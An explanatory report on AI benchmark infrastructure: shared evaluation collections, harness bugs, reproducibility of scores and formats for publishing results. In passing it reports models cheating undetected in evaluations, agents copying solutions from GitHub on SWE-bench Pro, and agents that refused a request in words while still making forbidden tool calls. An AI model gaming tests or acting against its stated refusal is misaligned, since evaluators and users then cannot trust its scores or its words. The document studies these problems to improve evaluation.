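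Funding has been short. In a funding proposal from autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact expected £53,000 from the UK institute for September to November. It had asked for enough to employ the equivalent of three full-time staff but could afford only 1.2, down from 1.5. Donors on the funding site Manifund gave the $50,000 it requested to cover the gap. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A London nonprofit called Generality Labs now maintains the collection. The November package page doesn't list its funders.

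The same proposal describes complaints from users, including six people at the UK institute and two at its US counterpart. They didn't fully trust the ports and repeated the quality checks themselves, the duplication that Inspect Evals was meant to end. They had also seen badly configured tools and undetected cheating by models. Arcadia Impact was asking for money, so it had a reason to stress unmet needs, but it seems less likely to have exaggerated users' distrust of its own product.

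### lm-eval, HELM and Harbor

Inspect Evals is one of several shared collections. Another, Harbor, is a framework for agent tasks that run in containers.

| Collection | What it standardises | How it marks versions | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals | Benchmarks written for Inspect, including agent tasks | Number and letter for each benchmark | Safety testing and research |
| lm-eval | Prompts and scoring, mostly for short text tasks | Number for each task | Comparing downloadable models |
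| HELM | Prompts, settings and measures across a chosen set of tests | Numbered releases | Public comparisons with item-level records |
| Harbor | Agent tasks and their containers | Publisher and name, sometimes a version | Testing and training agents |

lm-eval suits a developer who wants to compare many small models cheaply, including models that have not yet learned to follow instructions. HELM is more useful to someone who wants to inspect a published comparison, because its records include the prompts and replies. Version numbers don't fully protect either of them, as Batzner and colleagues' rerun of HELM with newer libraries showed. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, warn that lm-eval's tasks and code change continuously, so researchers should rerun every model instead of copying old scores from a table, unless the software versions match exactly.

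The Inspect Harbor package lets people run Harbor tasks in Inspect. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of benchmarks for Inspect, lists ports from Harbor and Inspect Evals together, and two ports of the same benchmark can differ in size. For example, Frontier-CS, a set of open-ended computer science problems, has 238 items in Inspect Evals and 172 in Harbor, whose port leaves out the research problems. Anyone who reports a Frontier-CS score therefore has to say which port they used.

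Contributors to Harbor sometimes run parity experiments, in which the same agent attempts the original benchmark and its Harbor port. For RExBench, which tests whether agents can extend existing research, an agent attempted two tasks three times each in both versions. It succeeded every time on one task. On the other, it succeeded in all three Harbor runs and two of the three original runs. This shows that the port works, but six attempts per version are too few to show that the two versions are equally hard.

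### Defects in 57 harnesses

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a study of what goes wrong in evaluation software. They chose 57 evaluation harnesses from GitHub, each with recent activity and at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks), and collected 19,638 reports that users and developers had filed by 6 January 2026. Two researchers labelled a random sample of 377 reports by hand. They then adjusted their instructions to the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 until its labels largely agreed with theirs, and had it label the rest. Of the 19,638 reports, 16,560 were about running evaluations.

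| Main cause | Share of the 16,560 reports |
|---|---|
| Missing feature | 24.3% |
| Missing or outdated documentation | 20.3% |
| Missing checks on inputs, outputs or internal state | 17.2% |
| Code that runs but gives wrong results | 8.3% |
| Change or failure in outside software or services | 7.6% |
| Faulty settings or defaults | 7.0% |
| Four less common causes | 14.3% |

Most of the reports don't describe wrong scores, and some are feature requests or questions. About 1,370 concern code that gives wrong results, and in just over half of those the error arises during scoring. Smaller differences in the table deserve little weight, because the two researchers initially agreed on the cause of only 78% of the reports they labelled.

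The 8.3% probably understates the problem of wrong scores, because users report a wrong score only if they notice it, whereas a crash stops their work. A bug in lm-eval gave LLaMA-3.1-8B nearly perfect scores on a set of summarisation tasks, and a user discovered it only by comparing the scores with a published paper. Llama-2-7B scored 61.5% on TriviaQA when one program generated its replies and 7.0% when another did. Zhao and colleagues trace this difference to incompatible handling of tokens and generation settings.

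Hugging Face's Evaluate library contained a simpler error. One of its measures, intersection over union, compares the area a model marks in an image with the correct area. It should divide the overlap by the combined area, counting the overlap once, but the code divided by the correct area alone. If both areas are 100 pixels and they share 50, the correct score is 50/150, or 33%. The faulty code gives 50/100, or 50%, which is just as plausible a score, so the error is easy to miss.

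A gold solver would miss this image error, because a perfect answer scores 100% under both formulas. Zhao and colleagues recommend running two independent implementations on the same data, which would easily catch the error because any partly correct answer can expose it. They also recommend testing known relationships between inputs and scores, for example that a perfect answer must never lower a similarity score. Only 8.8% of the harnesses can alert users when scores fall between runs.

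### How close a reimplementation comes

In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) built diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in almost any order instead of writing from left to right. To compare these with four earlier models, they rescored the earlier models on their own evaluation harness. They listed 18 of the new scores beside the published ones, a rare direct comparison.

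The median difference was about 2 points, and 16 of the 18 scores differed by no more than 5. Differences were smaller on the six tests of knowledge and mathematics, with a median of about 1 point and a maximum of 2.3. On the 12 coding results, the median difference was about 3 points, and two scores fell by more than 13.

One of those two was Dream-7B's score on HumanEval, which dropped from 57.9% to 44.5%, or 22 of the 164 problems. Dream-7B's developers had used random sampling and a separate program that cleaned up the model's code before testing it. Xue and colleagues used one decoding method for every model. The other large drop was Dream-Coder-7B's score on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, from 75.9% to 62.4%. Here the published score covers 378 problems and the new one covers 500, so the two runs did not even use the same test. (Inspect Evals' version of MBPP has 257.)

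Xue and colleagues conclude that the small median difference supports their harness. It does suggest that the harness has no general fault, but it is weak evidence about any one score. Their best HumanEval result for a model of similar size to Dream-7B is 64.0%, which is 19.5 points above Dream-7B's new score but only 6.1 above its published one. The order is the same either way, but the improvement looks more than three times as large against the new score.

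Lushtaku and colleagues gave up on matching published scores. JudgeArena, their open-source package, runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and m-Arena-Hard, four benchmarks in which a language model compares two replies. It keeps the original instructions but replaces the judging method, and a table in the paper gives the original judge and protocol for each benchmark. In the first version of Arena-Hard, for example, GPT-4 writes its own answer before choosing one of five verdicts. JudgeArena's judge gives each reply a score from 0 to 10, and a formula turns the difference into a probability:

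P(B is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3(s_B − s_A))).

Scores of 6 for A and 8 for B give B a probability of 65%. Lushtaku and colleagues say the results are not comparable with the published leaderboards.

They had a good reason to change the judge, since providers update and withdraw commercial models. OpenAI, for example, is retiring GPT-4o, the original judge for m-Arena-Hard. Once a judge is gone, nobody can reproduce the old scores exactly, so the package needs other evidence that it works. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges' decisions with human votes. With the same model as judge, their method and Arena-Hard's matched the human votes about equally well (0.17 and 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the replacement, although agreement was low for both.

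### Copying a flaw or fixing it

A contributor who finds a mistake in the original benchmark while porting it can copy the mistake, which keeps scores comparable, or fix it, which makes them more accurate. It is usually best to copy the mistake first and then fix it. Suppose a model has a published score of 70%, and it scores 69% on the port with the mistake and 76% after the fix. The contributor then knows that the port is close to the original and that the fix adds 7 points. If the contributor had fixed the mistake immediately, the 6-point gap between 70% and 76% could have come from the fix, a bug in the port or both.

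After that, the choice depends on what people use the scores for. Someone tracking models over several years may prefer to keep a small flaw that affects them all in much the same way. A flaw that rewards the wrong behaviour needs fixing, because comparable scores are of little use if an agent can pass by doing nothing. A flaw also needs fixing when a decision depends on the score itself, such as whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Contributors should never copy a security hole like the one in PaperBench, even temporarily.

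When a fix changes only the scorer, maintainers can rescore saved outputs from old models and publish both sets of results. If it changes the prompts or the environment, they have to run the models again, which costs more.

People also need to know whether they are using the fixed version or the original. UK AISI's catalogue has two entries called SWE-bench Pro, each with 731 programming tasks, but only one hides the project's version history and blocks GitHub to stop agents looking up solutions. Agents copied fixes from GitHub in runs that Liu and Han discarded, which suggests that scores on the two entries could differ greatly. A team that reports a score on "SWE-bench Pro" should therefore name the publisher and version. Maintainers should send their corrections to the benchmark's creators, who can release one fixed version for every harness to port.

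## Shared formats for publishing and reusing results

A benchmark score is of limited use on its own, even when the team that reports it ran a faithful port of the benchmark. Suppose a model scores 73% on a set of 500 legal questions. Another team needs the settings to repeat the test under the same conditions. It also needs the model's replies to check the scoring, count the unreadable answers or compare the model with another one question by question.

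A shared schema, an agreed list of fields and formats for recording a result, makes the missing information easier to publish. The broadest is Every Eval Ever, which accepts results from any harness, paper or leaderboard. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* dates its launch to February 2026. Batzner and colleagues designed the schema with detailed comments from about 40 researchers and looser feedback from about 110. They included a field if someone already reported it, most contributors thought it was needed to interpret or reuse a score, and other evaluators were likely to have the information.

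### One result in Every Eval Ever

This simplified record describes an invented model, Quill-7B, which a university tested on the legal questions:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "legal-500/quill-7b/1796083200",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1796083200",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example University",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
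  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "inspect_ai", "version": "0.3.286"},
  "model_info": {
    "id": "example-lab/quill-7b",
    "inference_engine": {"name": "vllm", "version": "0.6.0"}
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "legal-500",
    "source_data": {"source_type": "hf_dataset",
                    "hf_repo": "example-lab/legal-500"},
    "metric_config": {"lower_is_better": false,
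                      "score_type": "continuous",
                      "min_score": 0, "max_score": 1},
    "score_details": {"score": 0.73,
                      "uncertainty": {"standard_error": 0.0199}},
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {"temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 1024}}
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {"format": "jsonl",
                                  "file_path": "samples.jsonl"}
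}
```

The source block records which organisation is behind the result and how the contributor obtained it. Here `evaluation_run` means the record comes from an actual run, while `documentation` would mean someone copied the score from a paper or leaderboard. The block also gives the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer, since developers have more reason than outsiders to report a flattering score. The right value for this field is not always obvious. Example University is a third party, but the schema also has the value `self` for contributors who ran the test themselves. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a list of comments on the schema from July 2026, includes an open request to define the field more clearly.

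The model block identifies the model and how the evaluators accessed it. They name the platform if they used a hosted service, or the software if they ran the weights themselves, as the university did with vLLM. A separate field records the harness and its version.

Generation settings include the temperature, the maximum length of a reply and, for agents, the tools and limits. Contributors who don't know a setting leave it out or mark it as unknown instead of entering a default.

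The metric fields in Every Eval Ever show how to interpret a score. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test where lower is better, but poor as a share of programming tasks solved. The format also stores perplexity per token and per word as separate metrics.

The last field points to an optional second file with one line for each question. A line can hold the question, the correct answer, the model's reply, the score, the token counts and any error. For an agent, it can hold every message and tool call. Each line can also include a hash, a short code computed from the question and its correct answer, so people can match questions even if their ID numbers change. Batzner and colleagues matched questions by content when they reran HELM.

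Few people would fill in such a file by hand, so Every Eval Ever includes converters that build it from the logs of HELM, lm-eval and Inspect.

### Two scores for the same model

Suppose someone else copies a score of 81% for Quill-7B from the developer's own paper.

| | University's record | Developer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 73% | 81% |
| Origin | Evaluation run | Copied from a paper |
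| Harness | Inspect 0.3.286 | Unknown |
| Temperature | 0 | Missing |
| Replies | 500 | None |

If contributors submit two valid runs of the same evaluation, Every Eval Ever keeps both, and its maintainers do not decide which is correct. Each file has its own random identifier, so neither overwrites the other. The automatic check may warn about a likely duplicate but won't reject it. The database also keeps LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU scores and records which harness produced each one.

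Someone who finds both records for Quill-7B can't tell why the scores differ by 8 points. But the records show what to ask the developer for, and the university's record includes the model's replies, so anyone can check whether the university's scorer rejected good answers.

Contributors can't edit a record once the database has accepted it, because other people's analyses may depend on it. To correct a mistake, they add a new record and link it to the old one. They can also mark a record as retracted, with a reason. Batzner and colleagues describe this procedure as a proposal, because no one had yet disputed a record.

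### What the database contains

On 4 May 2026, the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, taken from 31 formats. The true number of models is lower because the database counts different spellings of the same name as separate models. For example, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" both appear among the 25 most tested models. "Human" is also listed as one of those 25. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers.

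Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each format fills in a field and then averaged the 31 formats.

| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark data | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum reply length | 23% |

This average gives a small, careful leaderboard as much weight as alphaXiv. If every result counts equally, fewer than 2% include the platform. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* cites the 2% for platforms alongside under 25% for temperature and attributes both figures to model providers. But the two figures use different averages, and most of the records didn't come from providers.

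Some fields are blank because they do not apply. An evaluator who runs a model locally has no hosting platform to name, and likelihood scoring does not use a temperature. Even so, enough information is missing that most scores in the database are unsuitable for close comparisons between models.

### Accepting incomplete records

Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 results, many from this database, and found no recorded temperature for 93.9% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In many cases nobody can recover the settings now. If the database required them, some contributors would probably enter a plausible guess, which is harder to detect than a blank.

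However, the database can keep growing without becoming much more useful for comparisons. Developers also have little reason to disclose more if the database accepts a score alone.

The format would avoid much of this problem if it required the main settings for new runs but allowed blanks for scores copied from papers. This would add little work, because harness logs usually contain those settings and the converters copy them. The source block already separates the two kinds of record. As a step in this direction, one commenter in the July review proposed requiring the type of deployment and, for models with public weights, a link to the weights.

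### Signals for readers

Evaluation Cards display results from Every Eval Ever together with information about the benchmarks and models. Reuel, Chim and colleagues designed them after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The cards have a detailed view for researchers and a plain-language summary for other readers. They show four signals but no overall grade.

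| Signal | What the card reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record has a temperature and maximum reply length, plus the harness, plan and limits for agents | Ignores random seeds and hardware |
| Completeness | Share of 28 documentation fields filled in | Doesn't judge the quality of the answers |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score | Depends on what contributors enter |
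| Comparability | Scores that differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters | Ignores chance |

At least one of the fields for reproducibility was missing in 96.5% of cases. The check is also lenient, since a result can pass with no record of the prompt.

The comparability signal rarely applies, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of this disagreement could be due to chance, since a difference of three tasks is enough to cross the threshold on a benchmark with 45 tasks.

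Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. The researchers conclude that developers document their evaluations less well than outsiders do. The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because someone who copies a developer's score from a paper may not copy the settings from its appendix. The comparison also depends on the relationship field, which Every Eval Ever's maintainers are still trying to define.

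The cards are more clearly useful for working out what a score refers to. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH traces back to its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, as reported by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. In Every Eval Ever, an average over a suite of tests looks the same as a score on a single benchmark, so one commenter in the July review had to write software to guess which is which.

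### Scores on model pages

Hugging Face hosts many of the models and datasets that evaluators use, so its pages are an obvious place to publish results. In February 2026, it introduced Community Evals, which shows scores on a model's page and combines them into a leaderboard on the benchmark's page. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) describes the aim as exposing scores that already exist in papers and elsewhere.

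Hugging Face requires even less information for a submission than Every Eval Ever does. According to its *Evaluation Results*, only the dataset, task and score are required, while the date, a link to the source and notes on the setup are optional. Anyone can submit a score for any model, and it appears with a "community" label without needing the developer's approval.

The developer can later remove the score by closing the submission. A benchmark's maintainers can also hide a model from their leaderboard, which removes its results for that benchmark from the model's page. Both rules help against false scores, but a developer could use the first to remove an accurate score that looks bad. Every Eval Ever protects readers better here because it keeps both sides of a disagreement.

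The EvalEval Coalition has written a converter that sends scores from Every Eval Ever to Community Evals, with a link back to the full record. It handles four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K. Before submitting a score, it looks for existing scores on the same dataset and task and flags any that differ. It doesn't compare settings, so it would also flag accurate scores that differ because they came from different prompts.

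The two projects use the word "verified" differently. On Hugging Face, it means the evaluation ran in Inspect on the company's own computing service. That is good evidence that the run took place, but Hugging Face overstates this by describing the badge as proof that others can reproduce the result. On Evaluation Cards, it means an organisation submitted the data through its own account, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*. A developer could therefore get a checkmark for a score that nobody else has checked.

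### Records of agents and of single questions

Masters and colleagues propose the rollout card, a package of files published with an agent's score. It contains the task, the agent's messages and tool calls, the results the agent received, the files it produced and the changes in its environment. Attempts that crash or are cancelled stay in the record, with that outcome as their status.

Every Eval Ever can also store an agent's messages and tool calls. Rollout cards add the reporting rule behind each score and a "drops manifest", a list of what the score left out. If an agent books the right flight but takes three hours, a success rate reflects only the booking, so the manifest would list the timing as unused. Anyone interested in speed would know to check the full record.

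OpenEval organises its data by question instead of by run. Each entry contains one question and the replies of all the models that answered it, with their settings and scores. The collection has more than 225,000 items from 64 benchmarks and over 8 million responses, or about 36 per item. This arrangement is useful for finding faulty questions or choosing items for a shorter benchmark, but a record of the whole run is more convenient for checking one model's published score.

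An evaluator can use several of these projects for the same test. For example, a team that runs GPQA in Inspect can convert its log to Every Eval Ever, which supplies the data for Evaluation Cards, and then send the score to Hugging Face. Rollout cards and OpenEval have separate formats, so publishing in them takes additional work.

### How much reuse could save

Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results in their database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000. They assume 230,000 evaluations of 1,000 questions each, with 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens per question. The low estimate uses the prices of a very cheap model, at 1.8 cents per evaluation. The high estimate uses an expensive model and adds 60% more tokens for a model that grades the answers, which brings the cost to $1.60 per evaluation.

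They call this estimate conservative because it leaves out agents, long reasoning and repeated runs, which can cost far more. But it may also overcount, because it treats every result as a separate run, and one run of a multilingual benchmark can produce a score for each language. More importantly, the estimate is the cost of replacing the data, not the amount anyone has saved. The database saves money only when someone uses a record instead of running a test, and a score recorded without settings or replies often can't replace a new run.

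Hugging Face argues that using each result from expensive benchmarks twice would save more than all compression methods combined. It gives no calculation, and the claim is doubtful. If every run served two teams that would each have paid for it, their total spending would fall by half. Ndzomga's method of selecting tasks of medium difficulty cut agent benchmarks by roughly half or more, so it could save a similar amount. Reuse has a clearer advantage for benchmarks that are hard to shorten, such as those that train a model for every item. Reuse also adds no sampling error, and a team can combine it with compression.

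Some tests are worth the cost of running again, even when the developer has published its outputs. A team that reuses those outputs can check the scoring, but it has to trust that they came from the released model under the stated conditions.

### Whether to publish full logs

Full logs let people study questions that the original evaluators didn't ask. Masters and colleagues reanalysed data from GAP, a safety test for agents that use tools, without making any new model calls. Of 4,855 cases in which the agent's written reply was safe, 1,002 (20.6%) included a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those the agent had refused the request in words. Masters and colleagues present this analysis as missing from the original work, which seems overstated because the GAP paper's title already says that safety in text does not transfer to tool calls.

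Reanalysis can also mislead. In logs from MAESTRO, a test of agent teams, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens, compared with 11,586 for the median successful run. Masters and colleagues see signs of wasteful coordination in this gap, but differences in task difficulty would produce the same pattern, since agents work longer on harder tasks and fail at them more often.

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some logs private. Published questions and answers can end up in training data. An agent's logs can contain personal information from emails or websites, and logs from tests of dangerous abilities may include usable instructions. Licences can also forbid republishing the material.

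The projects handle these risks differently. OpenEval makes all its data public, which gives researchers the most data but doesn't protect against leaks. Every Eval Ever lets contributors leave out the file of questions and replies. Hugging Face admits that Community Evals won't stop developers from training on test sets. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* mentions that some benchmarks require users to log in, but logging in doesn't restrict what they do with the data afterwards.

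Rollout cards offer the most detailed options for sharing evaluation records. Evaluators can publish the full record, remove parts of it, restrict access or release only a summary, and they state on the card what is missing and why. An evaluator could still cite privacy to remove an embarrassing failure, and Masters and colleagues acknowledge that the cards can't stop selective reporting.

Evaluators have strong reason to publish full logs for benchmarks whose questions are already public and harmless. For private or hazardous tests, they could publish a table with the item number, score, token counts and any error for each attempt. Readers could then compare two models item by item, apply a different rule for crashes and recalculate the cost without seeing the questions. Trusted outsiders would still need to see the models' replies to check the scorer. Every Eval Ever's item format suits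 such a table poorly because it requires a field for the question and correct answer.

### Withheld settings and wrong records

No format can make a developer disclose its settings. Every Eval Ever marks undisclosed settings as missing, and Evaluation Cards show a warning. IBM Research quotes Jan Batzner as expecting reporting to improve once the community sets a standard. That may happen, but the existing data describe the gaps at only one point in time, so they can't show whether the warnings have changed anyone's behaviour.

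Every Eval Ever's validator checks only whether a record has the right fields and types of value, so it will accept a score mistyped as 0.37 instead of 0.73. Converters can also introduce errors. If a question in an lm-eval log has no numerical score, the converter gives it a zero and marks the answer wrong. Readers who have the item file can catch both errors by recalculating the average and comparing it with the headline score.

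Schema changes may prevent some mistakes. The July review listed 79 open comments and no resolved ones. That list was made partway through the review, so it doesn't show that the maintainers ignored the comments. The comments cover basic matters, including how to name evaluations and when to enter "unknown".

### Adoption so far

Every Eval Ever had received more than a hundred data contributions by May 2026. Much of its content comes from a few large sources, so the number of results is a poor measure of how many evaluators use the format for their own work. Outside AI research, Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, proposes the schema as the base format for its AI test results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues say they have been in contact with the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart about Evaluation Cards, but don't say that either institute uses them.

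Community Evals has the advantage of appearing on pages people already visit. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reported that early reactions were few but mostly positive. Hugging Face began with four benchmarks and has since added others, including SWE-bench Verified. It still describes the feature as a work in progress and approves each new benchmark itself.

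Rollout cards have the least evidence of use by others. Masters and colleagues released 21 examples, 17 of which contain agents' records, along with software for making the cards. They made all the examples themselves, mostly from data that other teams had already published.
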